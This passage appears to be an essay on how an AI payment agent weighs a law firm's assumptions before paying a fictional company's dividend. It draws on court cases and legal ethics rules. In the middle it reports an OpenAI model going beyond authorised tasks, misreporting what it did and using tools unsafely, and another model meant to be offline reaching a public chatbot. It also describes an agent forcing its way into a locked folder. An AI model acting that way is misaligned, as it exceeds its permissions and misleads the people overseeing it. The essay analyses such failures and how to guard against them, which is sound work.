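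They would also need a realistic proportion of sound opinions. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 opinions rest on a false material assumption, and an agent catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the others. It would raise 45 justified alarms and 95 unjustified ones, so only about a third of its warnings would be right, and a treasurer might soon stop reading them. Halving the false alarms would raise the share of correct warnings to almost half, a larger gain than catching all 50 bad opinions would bring.

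The acceptable balance depends on the act. Scholars who discussed autonomous weapons at the workshop noted that a weapon too willing to fire will harm civilians, while one that wrongly refuses to fire at a lawful target can endanger the soldiers who depend on it. For most loans, a false alarm causes only a short delay while someone reads the ledger.

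## When an agent should check, and what it should do if an assumption is false

Pellworth Paper, a fictional family company, has sold one of its two mills, and its board wants to pay the shareholders a $40 million dividend. In this example, the law forbids a dividend that would leave the company owing more than it owns or unable to pay its bills on time, because the shareholders would be taking money that the creditors need.

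Pellworth's outside law firm has given an opinion that the dividend is lawful and does not breach the company's loan agreement. The opinion relies on a dozen factual assumptions, mostly taken from a certificate signed by the finance director. On 14 September the treasurer sends the opinion to an AI agent and tells it to pay the shareholders on 30 September. The agent works in the company's payment system and has permission to read the ledger, the board papers and letters from regulators.

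### Listing and sorting the assumptions

The agent begins by listing every fact the lawyers assumed, wherever it appears in the letter. It then marks the material ones and, for sums of money, works out how far the figure could be wrong without changing the conclusion, as with Brenlow's debt. Pellworth has assets of $210 million and debts of $150 million. After the dividend its assets would be $170 million, so the conclusion would still hold with an extra $20 million of debt.

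Deciding whether an assumption is material takes some legal judgement, and the agent may get it wrong. When in doubt, it should treat the assumption as material, because checking a harmless one wastes only a little time, while nobody will look again at a material one that the agent has dismissed as immaterial.

The agent then opens the records that it already has permission to use and that are likely to bear on the material assumptions.

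| The lawyers assumed that | Does the conclusion depend on it? | Record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The signatures on the board papers are genuine | Yes | Signing log | Supported |
| A majority of directors attended the vote | Yes | Board minutes | Supported |
| Pellworth's assets are worth $210 million | Yes, down to $190 million | June balance sheet | Supported |
| Its debts are $150 million | Yes, up to $170 million | Ledger | Supported |
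| Nobody has a claim on it that the balance sheet omits | Yes, above $20 million | Letters from regulators | Contradicted |
| The buyer has paid for the mill | Yes | Bank statement | Supported |
| Pellworth's bank has consented to the dividend | Yes | Signed consent | Supported |
| Pellworth can pay its bills on time for the next year | Yes | Cash forecast | Supported, as a forecast |
| No director knows of anything that makes the balance sheet misleading | Yes | None | Not addressed |
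| The company dates from 1961 | No | Charter, which the agent opened for the voting rules | Contradicted: 1962 |
| It employs 640 people | No | None needed | Not checked |
| Every shareholder belongs to the founding family | No | None needed | Not checked |

The important contradiction is in a letter from the state environmental regulator dated 4 September. The regulator estimates that cleaning up the riverbed beside the old mill will cost $28 million and asks how Pellworth will pay. If Pellworth owes that money, it will have debts of $178 million and assets of $170 million after the dividend. The finance director signed the certificate on 9 September, five days after the letter's date.

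The evidence for an assumption marked "supported" can be strong or weak. The finance director prepared both the June balance sheet and the certificate, so the fact that the two match shows little more than that the director was consistent. A statement that the agent downloads from the bank is much better evidence. New York's highest court made a similar distinction in 1908, in a case about company officers who had used the company's funds to pay their own debts. Asking the officers, who were "acting in their own interest", was not enough for the trust company that took the money, because it could have looked at the board's minute book just as easily.

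An agent that has reason to check a fact can end up searching records it should not open. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond the tasks OpenAI had authorised without checking back, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it would use external tools when doing so was unsafe. Both accounts draw on one Wall Street Journal report, and neither gives a failure rate or describes a task like checking an opinion. But an agent with these faults might open files it had no right to see while checking facts, and then misreport what it found.

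Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks, and that OpenAI finds it hard to keep an agent within its permissions while still letting it push through obstacles. The same trade-off applies when an agent finds a folder locked. It needs to be persistent enough to look for another record, but too much persistence may lead it to find a way into the folder.

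Pellworth can reduce the risk by telling the agent which records to try and when to stop. If the best evidence is in a closed folder, the agent should list the assumption as not addressed, name the folder and ask for access. It should do the same if somebody left the folder open by mistake, because being able to open a file is different from having permission to use it. Pellworth should also enforce these limits through its software, because an agent could send $40 million before people respond to an alert. Mint reports that in another incident in September 2026, a different OpenAI model that was supposed to be offline reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but the company took about two and a half hours to stop the training run.

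### The decision rule

An agent should check an assumption when

p × H > C

where p is the probability that the assumption is false, H is the harm that the check would prevent, and C is the cost of the check. The cost includes delay and the time that people spend on false alarms.

Suppose an unlawful dividend would do $5 million of harm on average, through unpaid debts, lawsuits and the cost of recovering money from shareholders. If a check catches 90% of false assumptions, H is $4.5 million. If 5% of such assumptions are false, the check is worth making if it costs less than $225,000. Searching the regulators' letters costs the agent almost nothing. If the search also flags 10% of true assumptions, and each false alarm uses $1,000 of a lawyer's time, false alarms add $95 to the average cost of a check.

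By the same rule, the agent should not check the year the company began, because H is zero. It should look at the signing log even though forgery is unlikely, because the check would be worth $4,500 even if only one set of board papers in a thousand were forged. These probabilities are guesses, but the two sides of the inequality are often so far apart that a rough guess is enough. When they are close, a person should decide.

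**Red flags** raise p. Suppose an independent survey of the riverbed would cost $300,000. The survey is not worth buying when p is 5%, but once the agent has found the regulator's letter and p is perhaps 30%, it is worth up to $1.35 million.

The Second Circuit's *Citibank, N.A. v. Brigade Capital Management, LP* (2022) shows how a court judges whether warning signs were strong enough to require an inquiry. In August 2020 Citibank was administering a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. It meant to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest, but it also sent them $894 million of its own money, the outstanding principal, three years before the loan was due. Ten investment managers, whose clients had received about $500 million, refused to return it. Under New York law, they could not keep money that was not yet due, or money that a reasonable inquiry would have shown to be a mistake.

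This federal appeals court identified four red flags. Nobody had told the lenders that a repayment was coming, although the contract required notice. The managers believed that Revlon was deeply insolvent. The loan was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar, so Revlon could have bought much of it back for far less. Four days earlier, Revlon had made its noteholders an offer designed to avoid repaying this loan early.

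The trial judge had ruled for the managers because they reasonably believed that the payment was intentional. It matched the debt exactly, and he thought such a large mistake by a sophisticated bank very unlikely. The Second Circuit said this was the wrong test, because a person can reasonably believe that a payment is genuine and still have enough doubt to make a phone call. To require inquiry, the chance of a mistake must be more than a mere possibility, but it need not be greater than 50%. This fits the decision rule that a small probability justifies a check that takes little effort when a lot of money is at stake. The court's reasoning applies well to an agent reading a legal opinion, though the case is about returning mistaken payments and so does not bind the agent.

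H is higher when the harm can't be reversed. If the treasurer had asked the agent to move $40 million between two of Pellworth's own accounts, the agent could reverse a mistake the next day. At 4% interest, the mistake would lose the company about $4,400 a day. With p at 5%, avoiding a one-day mistake would be worth about $220, which justifies only a quick check. A dividend is harder to reverse because several hundred shareholders could spend it before anyone asked for it back. Citibank noticed its mistake within a day, and some lenders voluntarily returned about $385 million, but it waited more than two years for the appeals court to rule on the rest.

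**Harm to outsiders** belongs in H too, although the principal may not feel it. Suppose $4 million of the $5 million would fall on Pellworth's suppliers and its workers' pension fund. If the company counted only its own $1 million, the survey would be worth $270,000 even with p at 30%, which is less than the $300,000 it costs.

The Second Circuit faced the same difficulty, because the managers had nothing to gain by calling Citibank and learning sooner that the money was not theirs. So the judges asked what a prudent person would have done if that person stood to lose money from a mistake and could prevent the loss by calling. An agent can apply the same test to losses that would fall on Pellworth's creditors. The limit on dividends exists to protect creditors, including suppliers, so the lawyers' conclusion concerns their losses even if the treasurer objects that the company does not insure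 its suppliers. If an opinion concerned a law that protects only the principal, losses to outsiders would count for less.

### Why a contradiction is a reason to ask

The agent now has a letter that contradicts a material assumption, but it may have misread the letter or missed something that explains it. At the rates already assumed, only about a third of the flags from a single check are correct, as in the proposed Brenlow test. The table shows the results of putting 1,000 assumptions through both this check and a second one whose errors are independent of the first's.

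| Stage | False assumptions | True assumptions | Share that are really false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Flagged once | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| Flagged by both checks | 40.5 | 9.5 | 81% |
| Flagged by one check, then cleared by the other | 4.5 | 85.5 | 5% |

An agent that refused to pay at the first contradiction would block many sound payments, especially when the opinion is long. If all twelve of Pellworth's assumptions were true and the agent checked every one, it would raise at least one false alarm 72% of the time (1 − 0.9¹²). Checking only the nine material ones would reduce that to 61%, and requiring a second independent check to confirm each flag would reduce it to about 9%. But the agent shouldn't ignore the letter either, because there is a one-in-three chance that the assumption is false. Asking somebody is a reasonable response to that much doubt and takes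 little effort.

How often a flag is correct depends heavily on how common false assumptions are. A single flag is correct about 8% of the time if only 1% of assumptions are false, and 69% of the time if 20% are. An agent working for a company whose past certificates have proved unreliable should therefore take each flag more seriously.

A second check helps only if it does not repeat the first one's mistakes. Citibank required three people to approve each payment. To keep the $894 million inside the bank, the employee entering the payment had to set three fields on a screen, but he set only one. His team manager and a senior manager both reviewed and approved the transaction because they also believed that one field was enough, so the three approvals gave little more protection than one. The software warned that money would leave the bank but did not give the amount, and the team manager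 clicked "yes" because he expected the interest to leave. The bank's manual listed all three fields, so a reviewer who had opened it would have been a better second check than another colleague with the same belief.

Running the same AI model over the same letter again has the same weakness. For Pellworth, reading the mill's sale contract would be a more independent check, since the buyer may have promised in it to pay for the cleanup. The agent could also ask the general counsel, the company's senior in-house lawyer, whether the regulator's estimate is still current.

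Records can be wrong or faked. A shareholder who wanted to stop the dividend could send a forged letter from the regulator, and an executive who wanted it paid could add a forged withdrawal. The agent should check who created a record, who could have changed it, and whether it came from the person whose statement it is being used to check. If the agent has permission to contact the regulator, it should get the number from an official directory, not the letter, because Marc Dreier's fraud victims called numbers he had supplied.

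The agent should also ask whether the record would look different if the assumption were false. Some of the lenders' managers checked that the repayment matched the debt exactly. The match was some evidence that Revlon meant to pay, because a random error was unlikely to produce the right amount. But Citibank's staff had entered the transaction as if Revlon were paying off the whole loan, so their mistake was bound to produce an exact match. The Second Circuit held that the match did not explain any of the four red flags, and that a call to Citibank would have settled the question.

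### From a question to a refusal

The agent's first response is a message to the treasurer, which might read:

> The lawyers' opinion on the 30 September dividend assumes that the balance sheet includes every claim on Pellworth. On 4 September the state environmental regulator wrote that cleaning up the riverbed at the old mill will cost about $28 million. I can't find that sum in the balance sheet. If Pellworth has to pay it, then after the dividend the company will owe $178 million and have $170 million in assets. I don't know whether the buyer agreed to pay, or whether the lawyers have seen the letter. Could you or the general counsel tell me? I am preparing the payments but will not send them until this is settled.

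The treasurer can open the letter, check the sums and see what the agent does not know. The agent does not claim that the dividend is unlawful or that the finance director lied. Washington Lawyer (2020) recommends a similar tone to lawyers asking clients for sensitive information. They can truthfully explain that they need it to protect the client from liability, and that the request is "not an accusation of wrongdoing."

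The agent has not disputed the lawyers' legal analysis. It has only checked facts that they wrote they had not investigated. Some lawyers might still find it disrespectful for an AI agent to question an assumption chosen by experienced counsel, and they would have more reason to object if the agent assumed they had overlooked the letter. The agent asks what they have seen because they may have read the letter and concluded that an estimate is not yet a "claim".

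If the letter is genuine and nobody has told the lawyers, the agent should suggest asking them for an opinion on the true facts. Pellworth should send them the regulator's letter, the sale contract and the original certificate together. If the treasurer asked only whether the dividend is lawful "assuming the buyer pays", Pellworth would get another opinion based on an unchecked assumption. It should send the same documents to any other firm it consults. Otherwise, a treasurer who disliked the first answer could get the one they wanted by leaving out the letter.

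The lawyers might conclude that the buyer's promise is enough, that the dividend must be smaller, or that Pellworth cannot pay one yet. If the regulator's figure is right, the company could pay up to $32 million before its debts exceeded its assets. But the agent should not send $32 million on its own initiative, because the board approved a different sum, the lawyers gave no opinion on this one, and paying it would leave no margin if the cleanup cost more.

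Meanwhile the agent should hold only the steps that depend on the doubtful fact. It can work out each shareholder's share, confirm their bank details and draft the notices. It should hold the payment, and it should not send the notices yet, because shareholders who read that money is coming may spend it.

Delay usually costs little. Holding $40 million for a week costs about $31,000 at 4% interest, while a 32% chance of $5 million in harm is an expected loss of $1.6 million. Checking on 14 September also gives the lawyers sixteen days, and an agent that waited until the morning of the 30th would have caused much of the delay itself.

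Other payments cannot wait. If the $40 million were the price of a business and the seller's offer expired at midnight, holding the payment could do more harm than making it. The agent should then call or message the most senior person available and suggest ways to keep both options open, such as paying the money into an account held by a neutral third party.

The last response is to **decline**. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 491 sets out a similar sequence for lawyers. A lawyer who knows that a client's plan is criminal or fraudulent must first consult the client, which normally includes asking whether anyone has misunderstood the facts. If there is no misunderstanding and the client persists, the lawyer must withdraw. The lawyer must ordinarily also decline or withdraw if the client refuses to supply information needed to judge whether a transaction is legal.

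If the treasurer replies, "The general counsel has cleared it," the agent can check this new representation by asking the general counsel. If the general counsel confirms having read the regulator's letter and explains why the dividend is still lawful, the agent has a lawyer's judgement on the true facts and should go ahead. If the treasurer writes only "pay it anyway", the agent should decline.

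The agent should not decline just because it failed to confirm something. It cannot establish what the directors knew, so that rule would block every dividend. It should also distinguish between legal risks. If the bank's consent had been missing, Pellworth's board might knowingly have risked a breach of contract, and the bank would have had remedies against the company. But the board cannot accept a loss on behalf of suppliers who do not know about it.

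The agent should openly decline to make the payment, hand over the unfinished work, and leave the records as they are. It should not stall or make the payment fail by entering a wrong account number. If an employee then made the payment by hand, the agent's message would be on file, and the employee could not easily claim later that nobody had mentioned the riverbed.

### When the principal already knew

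There may be an innocent explanation when a principal knows that an assumption is false. If the bank's consent had not arrived when the lawyers wrote their letter, they might have openly assumed that it had and expected Pellworth to wait for it. That counterfactual assumption works as a condition of payment, so the agent needs to confirm before 30 September that the consent has arrived, but it has no reason to suspect anyone.

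The regulator's letter is more awkward because its date means the finance director could have read it before signing the certificate. But a colleague may have opened it, or the director may have believed that the buyer was liable. Instead of guessing, the agent should send its question to the general counsel as well as the treasurer, because the person who signed a statement is a poor choice to judge whether it was false.

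The American Bar Association describes an Indiana ethics opinion about a woman who wanted a lawyer to draft a document giving her sole power of attorney over her wealthy grandfather's affairs. The lawyer had not spoken to the grandfather, and a paralegal had noticed his poor condition. The woman may have been telling the truth, but she stood to gain and her grandfather was at risk, so the lawyer had a duty to find out more before drafting the document. Pellworth's agent is in a similar position because its principal is the company, not the treasurer or the finance director.

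If the treasurer answers that everyone knows about the cleanup and that the lawyers don't need to know, the agent should not treat the opinion as support for the payment. Scott Blum's tax opinion failed to protect him partly because he had signed a statement that he knew, or should have known, was untrue. Pellworth's directors might get just as little protection from their opinion.

The treasurer might instead have told the agent at the start not to open the regulators' letters. There can be good reasons for this, including the confidentiality of legal advice. The agent should obey, but it should list the assumption as "not addressed, on the treasurer's instructions" in a report that the general counsel will see. The American Bar Association quotes the legal scholar Charles Wolfram's warning that a lawyer may not escape "the bright light of a clear fact" by looking away. A company that restricts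 its agent to avoid learning a fact should at least leave a record of the restriction.

### When nobody can check

No file records whether a director knows that the balance sheet is misleading. The agent could email all nine directors, but a director who was hiding something would be very unlikely to admit it. The check would take little effort but prevent almost no harm, so the decision rule does not require it. The Second Circuit similarly reasoned that a person is not negligent for failing to inquire when the answer would change nothing.

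A careful person can still be deceived. The American Bar Association cites an Iowa case in which a sophisticated, long-standing client deceived his lawyer about a fraudulent transfer. The court declined to infer that the lawyer had known, although disciplinary counsel called the circumstances "highly suspicious".

When the agent cannot reduce the uncertainty, the principal may be able to reduce the harm. Pellworth could pay $20 million now and the rest after its auditor has finished the year's accounts, or ask the directors for written promises that would support a claim if the directors were lying. The board should choose between these options, because each has drawbacks. If the board prefers to rely on the assumption, as the lawyers did, the agent can proceed, provided that the agent has reported the gap and found no red flag.

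The cost of the cleanup is uncertain in a different way, because nobody will know it exactly until the work is done. An independent survey might estimate it at between $12 million and $30 million, a range that includes the $20 million limit. The agent can report the range and the limit, but the lawyers should decide whether the dividend is lawful on such an estimate.

### When a fact changes later

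The lawyers gave their opinion as of its date, several weeks before the payment. Some of the facts cannot change in that time, such as whether a majority of directors attended the meeting, but others can. The bank might withdraw its consent, or Pellworth's largest customer might cancel its orders on 28 September and ruin the cash forecast.

The agent should mark which material assumptions can change and check those again just before it releases the money. Abu Zubaydah's interrogators, for example, changed their minds about him within weeks of the opinion. The agent need not reread the minutes, because it would almost certainly find the same answer.

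If the customer cancels on 28 September, the agent should go back to the treasurer and the lawyers, as it did over the riverbed. The relevant date for judging Pellworth's finances might be the day the board approved the dividend or the day the company pays it, and the agent should not decide which. If the customer cancels in October, the assumption was true when the lawyers relied on it and when the agent paid. The agent should still tell the treasurer, because nobody should use the September opinion to support another dividend.

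A change can also remove an obstacle. If the regulator reduced its estimate to $12 million, Pellworth would still have more assets than debts after the dividend. The agent should pass on the new letter and ask whether it can release the payment, because the lawyers may already be working from the old figure and a $12 million bill could still leave the company short of cash.

### Telling the lawyers or outsiders directly

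The agent could also have sent the regulator's letter directly to the law firm. The lawyers work for Pellworth, so the letter would stay within a confidential relationship, and they could correct their advice before anyone acted on it. They would also receive the letter even if an executive wanted to keep it from them. Lawyers who had said they knew of no contrary facts would probably be glad to see it.

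The argument against this is that a client decides what to tell its lawyers and when. On the figures above, the agent would also be wrong about two-thirds of the time after a single check. And the opinion giver may work for someone other than the agent's principal. If the agent belonged to a bank and the opinion came from the borrower's lawyers, as in the Brenlow example, a direct message could reveal the bank's confidential information.

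Pellworth could settle most of this in advance by authorising the agent to copy the law firm whenever it finds that the records contradict a material assumption. Without that permission, the agent should tell the general counsel, who can contact the firm the same day.

Telling outsiders is much harder to justify. The argument for it is that the suppliers and pensioners would bear most of the loss and cannot see the regulator's letter. If the treasurer, the finance director and the general counsel all wanted the dividend, others might not find out until the money was gone. A human employee who discovered this might feel obliged to report it, and some people would expect an agent to do the same.

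But if an agent wrongly told Pellworth's bank that the company was insolvent, the bank could demand repayment, and a healthy company might fail. That harm would be as irreversible as an unlawful dividend. Anyone who could plant a convincing letter in Pellworth's files could also use the agent to spread the accusation. Companies would then keep their agents away from sensitive records, and the agents would find fewer false assumptions.

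These reasons seem strong enough that the agent should normally not report the problem to outsiders unless the law requires it or the company has authorised it. The agent can still raise the problem inside the company, and if the executives dismiss it, can go to the board or its audit committee, the directors who oversee the accounts, as long as the company has given it that route. Pellworth should set up this route before it gives the agent access to its payments, and should tell the treasurer to expect an unanswered question about the riverbed to reach the directors.
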